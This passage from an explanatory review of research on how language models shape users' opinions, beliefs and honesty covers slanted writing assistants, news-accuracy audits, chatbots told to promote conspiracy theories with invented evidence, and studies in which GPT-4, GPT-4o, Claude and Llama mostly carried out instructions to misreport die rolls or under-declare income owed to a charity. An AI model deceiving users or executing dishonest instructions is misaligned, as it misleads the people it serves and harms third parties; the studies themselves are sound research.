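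Self-perception could still explain a change of opinion in writers who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions. Some of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed rejected a suggestion and then wrote their own version of the same point, or argued against it. If a writer did this with every suggestion, the assistant would still have influenced her choice of subject, and she could later infer her opinions from the resulting essay.

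### Slanted tools and ordinary ones

The assistants in all these experiments were instructed to take sides. In the social media experiment, 86% of the complete sentences they suggested supported the assigned view. The half-point shift is therefore an estimate of a deliberately slanted tool's effect, and an ordinary email program would presumably have less. Naaman says in Neuroscience News that people used to ask his team why anyone would bias an AI on purpose, but that doing so now seems very plausible. An assistant without such instructions still suggests some arguments and not others, but its leanings are likely to be weaker and to vary by topic.

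The nearest evidence on unaltered models concerns what people write, not what they believe afterwards. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Roughly half of those 55 had it write little or nothing. Among the rest, who used it heavily, the share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher than among people with no AI. But these heavy users chose how much to use the model, and people with no strong opinion about money may be the most willing to let it write their essay. They were about as satisfied with their essays as everyone else, although they found them less creative and less like their own voice.

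Abdulhai and colleagues avoided that problem by using 86 student essays on self-driving cars written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They had small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise the essays, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for the cars. Anthropic's Claude Haiku, instructed to correct only the grammar, rewrote this so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed the "perhaps". Revisions by all three companies' models tended to move the essays towards support for self-driving cars.

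A student who missed that change would hand in an argument she had not made. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how such edited drafts alter readers' impressions of the writer. The essays cannot show whether the student would also come to believe the argument. Revising a finished draft is also very different from suggesting words during a pause, because the writer has already done her thinking by the time the draft is finished. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

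The experimental setting could exaggerate the effect in another way. Someone told by a website to spend a few minutes writing about fracking starts with few thoughts of her own, so the assistant can sway her more easily. By contrast, the school governor has sat through meetings about tests and knows roughly what she wants to say. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, although only about 14% of those in the social media experiment mentioned the assistant's possible effect on opinions when asked the study's purpose.

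### How long the shift lasts

Both co-writing studies measured opinions in the same session as the essay. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, found that nearly all experiments in the field measured opinion immediately and that follow-ups were rare. Jakesch and colleagues thought the change in their participants was probably temporary.

Experiments on chatbots that openly argue with people offer a rough guide to how long these shifts last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the first two studies of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. If opinion shifts from co-writing faded at the same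 rate, a half-point shift would shrink to about 0.2 points after a month and less than 0.1 after five to ten months.

The comparison could mislead in either direction. A chatbot gives its user a sustained argument, which may have a more lasting effect than a few suggested phrases. But people are often more convinced by reasons they have worked out for themselves, and several of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed had supported the assistant's points with stories from their own lives. Daily users would also see new suggestions long before an earlier shift had faded. If those suggestions kept favouring the same view, the effect might build up, or it might level off after the first few essays.

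## False and misleading answers

A writing assistant can sway someone's opinion without suggesting anything untrue. But LLMs also produce false statements, usually by accident and sometimes because someone told them to.

When the British consumer organisation Which? asked ChatGPT "Do I need travel insurance?", the chatbot mistakenly answered that insurance is mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, a group of European countries with a common visa policy. Only travellers who need a visa have to buy insurance, and UK residents don't need one.

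A true but one-sided answer misleads, as when a search summary lists the benefits of raw milk but not the risk of E. coli. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got their facts right but lent conspiracy theories some legitimacy by leaving out context.

An answer is deliberately deceptive only if a person wants the user to believe something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed it to invent evidence. One participant was 49% confident at the start that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and 99% confident after a few minutes with the chatbot.

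Someone who fact-checks each statement in an answer will catch errors and fabrications, but can easily miss that the answer leaves out something important.

### Overreliance

Overreliance means accepting answers more often than their accuracy warrants. If a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a user accepts 95 of its answers, she has accepted at least 15 wrong ones. Accepting exactly 80 would not guarantee a better result, because she might reject some correct answers and accept wrong ones instead. Researchers therefore need to know how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

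Surveys mostly measure trust in AI answers. Which?'s *Can you trust AI?* reports a survey of 4,189 UK adults in September 2025, in which about half of AI users, and two thirds of frequent users, trusted the information they got to a "great" or "reasonable" extent. About one in five always or often relied on AI for medical advice. Checking seems to be less common than trusting. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

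Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports two reasons that the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, has suggested for why people follow wrong advice from automated systems. They may overlook signs of an error, or they may consider the system's judgement better than their own. Neither is foolish if the system is nearly always right, so its accuracy matters.

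### How often the answers are wrong

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC audited AI assistants' answers about the news. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

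The 45% figure includes accurate answers with missing or misleading sources, though people sometimes quote it as an error rate. About a fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini raised the average. The Sofia Globe's *Study: AI assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time* reports that 76% of Gemini's answers had significant issues, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The journalists who rated the answers knew the subject well, but they worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for readers.

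Researchers and companies have since published audits that use other methods. Mirac Suzgun and James Zou describe theirs in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* covers a test that the start-up Oumi ran for the New York Times. Forum AI, a company that evaluates how AI models handle news, presents its audit in *Introducing NewsBench*.

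| Audit | What it tested | Who or what judged the answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, 2025 | Over 3,000 answers to news questions in 14 languages | Journalists | About 20% had major accuracy problems |
| Stanford HAI, February 2026 | 12,600 multiple-choice answers about that day's BBC news | Answer key | Best chatbot 95.6% correct |
| The Decoder, October 2025 and February 2026 | AI Overviews on 4,326 searches with short factual answers | Answer key | 85% correct, then 91% after a model upgrade |
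| Forum AI, 2026 | 12,542 answers on politics, economics, health and other topics | AI judges | About 30% had at least one factual error |

The results differ so much partly because the audits count different things. An answer to a multiple-choice question contains one claim, while a long answer about the economy may contain twenty. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right, about a third of such long answers will contain an error. A chatbot could do very well in the Stanford audit and badly in Forum AI's. Multiple choice is also easier. When Suzgun and Zou had the chatbots answer in their own words, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points.

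Forum AI found errors in about 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. Its AI judges agreed with a panel of human experts 86% of the time. The small gap between Claude and Grok therefore means little, but ChatGPT's lower error rate is probably real. Many of the errors were precise and plausible. For example, Gemini put the 2026 rise in certain health insurance premiums in Arkansas at 65% to 67%, when regulators had approved an average of about 22%. Almost a quarter of all answers also failed the company's test of neutrality.

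Most of the errors in the Stanford audit arose when the chatbot searched for information. In 39% of wrong answers it had not found a relevant source, and in another 33% it had used a source on the same subject with different facts. One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian, which a BBC Hindi article had given as 7%. The chatbot found an English-language website that gave 10% to 12% and answered 10%. Such substitutions help explain why accuracy averaged 79.3% on questions from the BBC's Hindi service and about 90% on those from the other five services.

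Links do not always help a reader catch such mistakes. In Oumi's test, the linked pages did not confirm 56% of the correct AI Overviews in February, up from 37% in October, so the overviews had become harder to check even though they were more accurate. Google said the study had "serious holes". Oumi also did not test whether people would have done better with ordinary search results.

### Questions that contain a mistake

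People often ask questions that contain a misremembered name or number. Suzgun and Zou imitated this by changing one detail in each question about American and Canadian news. The accuracy of four leading chatbots fell from 88–96% to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the full paper on the audit, reports that the most vulnerable model accepted the false detail and made up an answer to fit it 64% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but still answered only 55% of the questions correctly.

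Chatbots did much better with well-known propaganda. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught the falsehood (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and spread fewer of them uncritically than the search engines did, though AI summaries above search results did worse. A year earlier, chatbots had given wrong answers to 35% of the questions in a NewsGuard audit, but that audit used different questions.

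Perhaps chatbots handle propaganda better than details a user has misremembered because journalists have usually debunked the propaganda already, so a search turns up the correction. Nobody has written a correction of one user's mistake. This can't be the whole explanation, because when the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims online, it got misinformation both before and after it had published its own articles on them.

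Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports more reassuring results for everyday civic questions. The charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. None of the chatbots repeated the main false claims circulating about the more sensitive topics. More often, they presented outdated information as current or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

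### Detail, tone and memory

An audit doesn't measure whether readers believe the answers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 304 Americans rated their belief in factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI response to each. Some responses gave one fact and one source, while others gave several of each, with statistics. The tone was hesitant ("I'm not sure"), plain, or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

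Beliefs moved towards the LLM's position by an average of 10.6 points when its tone was hesitant, 15.6 when it was plain and 13.2 when it was emphatic. Extra detail added almost 4 points. People were also more likely to change sides when the tone was plain than when it was hesitant, but an emphatic tone had no such effect. Wu and colleagues noticed that the LLM rarely hedged unless instructed to, so its normal tone was also the most persuasive.

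Participants did not know that the AI's answers to the factual questions were always correct. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 80%, so they still chose the wrong answer one time in five after reading the right one, which means they relied on the AI too little. But an LLM can supply details and sources for a false answer as easily as for a true one. In an experiment by Danry and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, AI explanations that presented false claims as true, or true claims as false, persuaded people more than accurate explanations did.

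Chatbots can also change what people remember seeing. In 2024, Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a robbery and then questioned them. Five of the questions were misleading. One implied that the robbers had come by car, when they had arrived on foot. Participants who answered an LLM chatbot that affirmed their mistaken answers formed about 1.7 times as many false memories as people who answered the same questions in a written survey, and over three times as many as people who got no misleading questions. They had just as many false memories a week later. The experimenters designed the chatbot to mislead, so the result does not show how often ordinary chatbots have this effect, but a user who describes an event wrongly to an agreeable chatbot is in a similar position.

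### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues tested deception on a larger scale in conspiracy experiments that first appeared in January 2026, and have since extended the work to four experiments with 3,996 American adults. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 took part. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory. Participants rated their belief again after the conversation, which typically lasted five to ten minutes.

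The table gives the average change in belief, in points. Except where it states otherwise, the researchers permitted the models to invent evidence.

| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
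| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Both unconstrained versions of GPT-4o changed beliefs about as much when arguing for a conspiracy theory as when arguing against it. The effects in the first experiment were d = 1.19 and d = 1.06, compared with about 0.25 for search summaries. The gap is this large partly because the researchers admitted only people near the middle of the scale, so the standard deviation was only about 11 points. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the same shifts would have given a d of about 0.5.

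The averages also hide a difference in how many people changed their views sharply. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Deception more often persuaded people that a theory might have some truth to it, while a smaller number of people gave up a theory almost completely after hearing the case against it.

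Participants rated the chatbot that misled them more highly than the one that argued against the theory. In the first experiment, they gave the misleading chatbot 6.2 out of 10 for telling them something new, compared with 5.1 for the other, and rated its arguments as stronger (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5). They also found it more collaborative and no more biased, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after using it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people had picked theories they found partly believable, so the misleading chatbot was agreeing with them. A company that relied only on user ratings would not discover the deception.

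People who trusted AI more were easier to sway in either direction, but frequent users of AI were harder to sway. This fits the idea that the two search experiments had different results on trust because trust can reflect either faith in machines or experience of using them.

Afterwards, the researchers told everyone in the misled group that the AI might have used false information, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had reached 99% confidence about chemicals from aircraft ended at 10%. This is encouraging, but the correction came within minutes and began with that warning, which people deceived by a chatbot at home don't get. The researchers could not measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because it would have been unethical to send people away with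 them.

### Why factual arguments work

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) examined which part of a conversation with an AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories. Its 2,193 participants were believers, with an average starting belief of about 81 out of 100. In the first of two experiments, an ordinary debunking conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. When the researchers instructed the AI to persuade people without facts or reasoned arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

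No other change clearly weakened the effect. Its size did not detectably differ when participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds, when the conversation was presented as a debate, or when the replies were half as long. But this experiment would probably have missed any difference smaller than 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the whole effect. In the second experiment, one message tailored to the participant had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. People who chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, hardly changed their views.

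Believers in conspiracy theories therefore respond to evidence, and most of the chatbot's influence comes from supplying it rather than from building rapport. But this also helps explain how a chatbot can mislead. The conversations in the first three experiments on promoting conspiracies contained about 35 claims each and typically lasted five to six minutes, so participants met a new claim roughly every ten seconds. Nobody can check claims at that speed, so a false claim that looks like a fact can be as persuasive as a true one.

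### Whether conversation favours the truth

In experiments where a person instructed the AI to mislead and let it invent evidence, belief in true and false conclusions rose about equally, except among very large changes of mind. Under these conditions, the results give little support to the hope, encouraged by successful debunking, that talking to AI will generally move people towards the truth.

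Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by about two thirds, but arguing against one worked about as well as before. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory at all, and it often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the influence of the standard model. It could mislead people with mostly true statements by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

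Developers can also build such a limit into a model. Claude, Gemini, Grok and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 all received the same instructions to promote conspiracy theories, but GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations, and average belief in it fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were false. Developers have since replaced all four models, so these results can't be used to rank their current products.

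People were also more careful about what they would pass on than about what they believed. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. After the chatbot argued against a theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for one, the share rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance. Participants may have worried about their reputations. But they only imagined posting, and people can repeat a rumour to a friend without publishing it.

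Most chatbots are not instructed to mislead, so their influence depends largely on how accurate they are. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, people judged 63% of factual claims correctly on their own. Someone who does no better than that would be right more often if they accepted every answer from a system that is right 90% of the time, even though they would also believe all its mistakes. This gain could disappear when the question contains an error or the person already knows the subject well. None of these experiments tracked whether people's beliefs became more accurate as they used a chatbot in everyday life.

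*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested how well 19 models could persuade nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Models were most persuasive when they filled their arguments with information, but the training and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A campaign that asks only for a convincing chatbot could therefore spread false claims without meaning to.

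## Unethical advice and dishonest delegation

LLMs could affect how honestly and considerately people behave, as well as what they believe. Suppose a salesman is claiming his travel expenses. A chatbot could advise him to add a dinner he never had, or add it for him when his only instruction was to get back as much money as possible. Long conversations with a chatbot could also change his principles, for instance by persuading him that a rule matters less than its results. Or he could get used to dealing with a machine that needs no consideration, and become less considerate towards his colleagues.

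Researchers have studied these four possibilities (bad advice, dishonest delegation, changed principles and carried-over habits) in separate experiments.

### Advice to lie about a die roll

Economists often measure dishonesty with a die. Participants roll it in private, report the number and earn more for a higher one. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but the average shows how honest the group was. Honest reports would average about 3.5, so a large group that reports well above that almost certainly includes liars. People who lie in this game are also more likely to dodge fares on public transport, so the measure has some connection with ordinary life.

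Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, used the game to test the effect of advice. They paid people to write short texts encouraging either honest or dishonest reports, and trained the LLM GPT-J on these texts to write similar ones. They then recruited 1,817 people through Prolific. Most read one piece of advice before rolling the die, and a comparison group read none. Reporting a one was worth 50p and a six £3, but only one participant in ten, chosen at random, received the money.

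The table gives the results for people who read no advice and for those who knew only that their advice was equally likely to come from a person or an AI.

| Advice | Average report | Amount above 3.5 | Reported a six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 0.48 | 20.7% |
| Honest, from the AI | 4.00 | 0.50 | 21.9% |
| Honest, from a person | 3.92 | 0.42 | 19.3% |
| Dishonest, from the AI | 4.59 | 1.09 | 32.4% |
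| Dishonest, from a person | 4.58 | 1.08 | 38.9% |

Dishonest AI advice raised the average reported die roll by 0.61 points, from 3.98 to 4.59. A completely honest group would have averaged 3.5, so only the amount above 3.5 reflects lying. That amount more than doubled, from 0.48 to 1.09, and would have been 2.5 if everyone had claimed a six. The 15% rise in the average report therefore understates the effect on lying.

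The share of reported sixes gives a rough idea of how many people lied outright. If a sixth of each group really rolled a six and all of them reported it, then about 5% of the rest falsely claimed a six without advice, and about 19% did so after dishonest AI advice. Most people therefore did not fully follow the advice.

Honest advice had no detectable effect on lying, but the experiment's margin of error includes a reduction of about 0.3 points, which would be more than half of the lying that occurred without advice.

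Advice written by people had much the same effect as advice from the AI, and participants who guessed which they had read were right 49.9% of the time. Telling people the source did not weaken the effect. Those who knew that an algorithm had written their dishonest advice reported an average of 4.61. This may be because people use such advice as an excuse, and an excuse from a machine may work as well as one from a person.

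The participants' own answers partly support that explanation. Among those who knew the source, people who had read dishonest advice rated inflating the number as more justifiable (41 out of 100, against 28 for people who had read honest advice), more common (76 against 67) and more appropriate (34 against 26). But they answered after reporting their rolls, so some may have been excusing what they had just done. Most participants still considered themselves, rather than the adviser, mainly responsible for their reports.

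Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, repeated the analysis with the original data and confirmed the main results, which also held under other statistical methods. A calculation error is therefore unlikely, but they did not repeat the experiment, so their work does not show that a new group of people would behave the same way.

*The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) provides a second sample, though from largely the same team. The experiment used GPT-2, an even older model, and a version of the game in which two players earned money only if they reported the same number. The player who reported first averaged 4.22 both without advice and after honest AI advice, and 4.99 after dishonest AI advice. The amount above 3.5 therefore doubled in that experiment too.

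Both models predate ChatGPT, and participants read a single paragraph without being able to ask questions about it. A current chatbot could argue more persuasively and answer objections, but it might also refuse to recommend cheating. These experiments measure how people respond to dishonest advice, not how often chatbots give it.

Chatbots' ethical advice may usually be quite good. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's advice with the columnist's on dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. The 187 judges, who included business students, scholars and clergy, rated the two as about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose.

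People may also rate advice highly without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants found the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, and also more sycophantic. Yet their real-money donations did not differ between the three groups.

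Perhaps advice changes behaviour most easily when it permits something people already want to do. Lying about a die roll earns money, while giving to charity and honestly reporting a low roll both cost money. This would explain why dishonest advice changed behaviour and honest advice did not. But advisers in the donation experiment may have encouraged some people to give more and others to give less, so that the effects cancelled out in the average.

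### Letting a machine cheat

A person who wants to cheat can also leave the cheating to a machine. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a version of the die game in which participants saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

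In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans either to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple computer program report them. People who delegated gave their instructions in one of three ways:

| How participants reported | What they had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Enter each number | 95% |
| Through rules | State what the program should report for each number from one to six | About 75% |
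| Through examples | Choose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest reports for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Through a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever kind of instruction was available, and their rates of honesty were very similar to those in the first experiment.

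Köbis and colleagues explain these results by the discomfort people feel when cheating makes them see themselves, or be seen by others, as dishonest. Someone who sees a three and types a six knows that he is lying, but someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the program to work out the lie and can tell himself that he only asked for a good result. The salesman who asks for the largest possible refund, without mentioning a dinner, has the same excuse. In Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, calls this gap between people and their actions a "convenient moral distance".

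Moral distance may not fully explain the cheating. People who wrote rules had to spell out the lie ("if the die shows three, report six"), yet they cheated much more than people who reported the results themselves, which the researchers had not expected. Perhaps writing one dishonest rule is easier than telling a series of lies. The researchers found no clear pattern when they asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions, so the evidence for moral distance comes from participants' behaviour.

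The drop in honesty from 95% to 15% with goal-setting probably overstates how many people became dishonest. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the very end counted as honest, so someone who picked a setting at random would count as honest 14% of the time, close to the 15% the researchers found. A participant who moved the dial one notch from full accuracy counted as a partial cheat, even if she meant only to avoid the extreme. Still, goal-setting seems to increase cheating. The main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

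### LLMs that carry out dishonest instructions

Those experiments did not use LLMs, which take instructions in ordinary language. In a third study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for a human agent and for a chatbot, either of which would report the rolls for them. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, a rate similar to the one for written rules. Requests to cheat were not detectably more common for the chatbot than for the person.

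GPT-4 and 975 people received the instructions, and the people earned a bonus for each report that matched what the writer of the instructions wanted. Both nearly always followed honest instructions. When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time, while people complied only 42% of the time, even though they lost the bonus when they refused.

In this study, 55 of the 390 participants asked the chatbot to cheat as much as possible. At that rate, about 141 of every 1,000 people would make such a request. GPT-4 would carry out about 131 of these requests, and human agents about 59. Switching from human agents to GPT-4 could therefore more than double the number of lies, even if people became no more willing to ask for them. The number could rise further if people delegate more tasks because a chatbot is cheaper and quicker than a human assistant.

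The researchers also gave requests for full cheating to three newer models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, as did GPT-4 in this test. Meta's Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time.

The researchers then tried to stop the cheating with guardrails, which were short messages added to the models' instructions. One was a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair. Another was a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the strictest forbade misreporting under any circumstances. The researchers put each guardrail either at the end of the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model and users normally don't see.

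GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating regardless of which message it received or where the message appeared. The other three models mostly stopped only when the strict ban came at the end of the user's message. This solution is hard to apply widely because someone who wants a chatbot to cheat will not add a ban, so a company would have to foresee each form of cheating and attach a suitable ban to the user's request.

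A die game with stakes of a few cents is rather artificial, and an LLM might treat a request to cheat in it as harmless play. In the fourth study, participants therefore earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, and then declared their income. A 35% tax on the declared income went to the Red Cross, so under-reporting took money from a charity that most participants strongly supported.

The models were more honest in this setting but still less so than people. GPT-4 followed 61% of instructions to declare nothing, compared with 26% for human agents. Participants also asked the chatbot to cheat slightly more this time, wanting it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for a human agent. That difference is small for one person but could matter to a tax authority. The researchers excluded 257 of the 993 people they recruited because their instructions made no sense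 for the task, so the results describe people who understood it fairly well.

Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies, and the newer models may refuse more often. For example, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. But a model that refuses to promote a conspiracy theory might still overstate someone's expenses when asked.

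Guardrails would also do less for vague requests, such as the salesman's instruction to get back as much money as possible, because these contain no explicit request to lie that a model could refuse. The model has to detect on its own that the easiest way to get the result is dishonest. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding designs that let users claim not to know how the machine will interpret their instructions, and they suggest always letting people do a task themselves. After both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% of participants in the third and fourth studies said they would rather do it themselves in future.

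### Conversations that change moral principles

The salesman could cheat once and still believe that cheating is wrong. But if his principles changed, that could affect many later decisions, including some he makes without AI.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether chatbots can cause such a change. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o. The rule-based chatbot argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. The outcome-based chatbot argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results.

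Researchers usually study these principles with dilemmas about causing harm. For example, the captain of an overcrowded lifeboat could throw an injured passenger overboard to keep the boat from sinking with everyone in it. This would break a rule against killing but should save more lives. However, someone who approves may not care about the results and may simply be untroubled by killing.

Process dissociation, a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013, separates these possibilities by adding a second kind of dilemma. In this version, the captain could throw the passenger overboard to make room for the luggage. Both principles now forbid it. The method uses two figures for each person:

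- C is the share of dilemmas in which the person rejects the harm when both principles forbid it.
- I is the share in which the person rejects the harm when the principles conflict.

It assumes that concern for outcomes settles a person's answer with probability U. When it does not, a rule against harm settles the answer with probability D. If neither applies, the person accepts the harm. When both principles forbid the harm, either one can lead to rejection, so C = U + (1 − U) × D. When they conflict, only the rule can, so I = (1 − U) × D. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the outcome-based score, and rearranging the second gives the rule-based score:

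U = C − I

D = I / (1 − U)

Suppose Anna and Ben both reject the harm in 4 of 10 dilemmas where the principles conflict. By a simple count, they would be equally utilitarian. But Anna rejects it in 8 of the 10 dilemmas where both principles forbid it, and Ben in only 5. Anna's outcome-based score is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and her rule-based score is 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. Ben's scores are 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44. Ben scores lower on both principles because he often accepts harm that does little good.

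In the first experiment by Lyu and colleagues, participants judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, and judged each dilemma again after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they judged them all again without a chatbot. Of the 160 people recruited, 124 remained in the final analysis; most of the others had missed a session. These 124 participants exchanged about 49 messages each with their chatbot.

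The table shows average scores, which the researchers standardised so that one unit is roughly one standard deviation.

| Chatbot | Score | Before | With the chatbot | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Outcome-based | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based | Rule-based | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based | Outcome-based | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

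Each chatbot raised the score for its own principle by more than 0.8 and had no detectable effect on the other score. Two weeks later, about 72% of the rule-based chatbot's effect and about 81% of the outcome-based chatbot's effect remained. Lyu and colleagues suggest that outcome-based principles may last longer, because only the fall in rule-based scores was statistically significant. But with such a small sample, the two falls (0.23 and 0.16) are too similar to support that conclusion.

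The researchers interpret the lasting effect as a sign that people had adopted the chatbots' principles. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, which allows a simpler explanation. Someone who had agreed with a chatbot that the captain should save the boat could remember that conclusion two weeks later without applying the principle to anything else. New dilemmas at the last session would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

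The second experiment partly addressed this by asking about politics. Its 274 American participants judged the dilemmas with the rule-based chatbot, with the outcome-based chatbot or on their own. They then rated their support for 11 policies, including mandatory vaccination, a right to abortion, the death penalty and the torture of terrorists. The chatbots had not discussed any of these policies as political questions.

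Users of the rule-based chatbot had higher rule-based scores (d = 0.77) and lower outcome-based scores (d = −0.75) than people who had no chatbot. The outcome-based chatbot raised outcome-based scores (d = 0.67). The researchers then estimated how much each chatbot changed policy views through the change in moral scores. By this estimate, higher rule-based scores reduced people's willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies and their agreement with 10 of them. Agreement fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale for abortion rights and by 0.44 for mandatory vaccination. The outcome-based chatbot had no detectable effect on policy views through moral scores.

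Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules are reluctant to approve any new policy that might violate a moral value, whereas people who think about outcomes can still disagree about what they will be. This would explain why support fell both for abortion rights, which American conservatives tend to oppose, and for torture, which liberals tend to oppose.

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the estimates depend partly on the link between people's moral scores and their policy views, and neither was randomly assigned. Religious people, for example, might have high rule-based scores and also oppose abortion for other reasons. People were randomly assigned to the groups, so a difference in policy support between the groups would be stronger evidence. Second, every question was about introducing a policy, so a conversation that only made people more inclined to say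 no would have produced the same pattern as a change in their principles.

The experiments show that a chatbot can shift moral judgements considerably when it argues for one moral theory across 20 dilemmas. Few people use chatbots this way, and commercial chatbots do not usually defend a single theory. They may more often approve of what a user has already done.

### From bots to people

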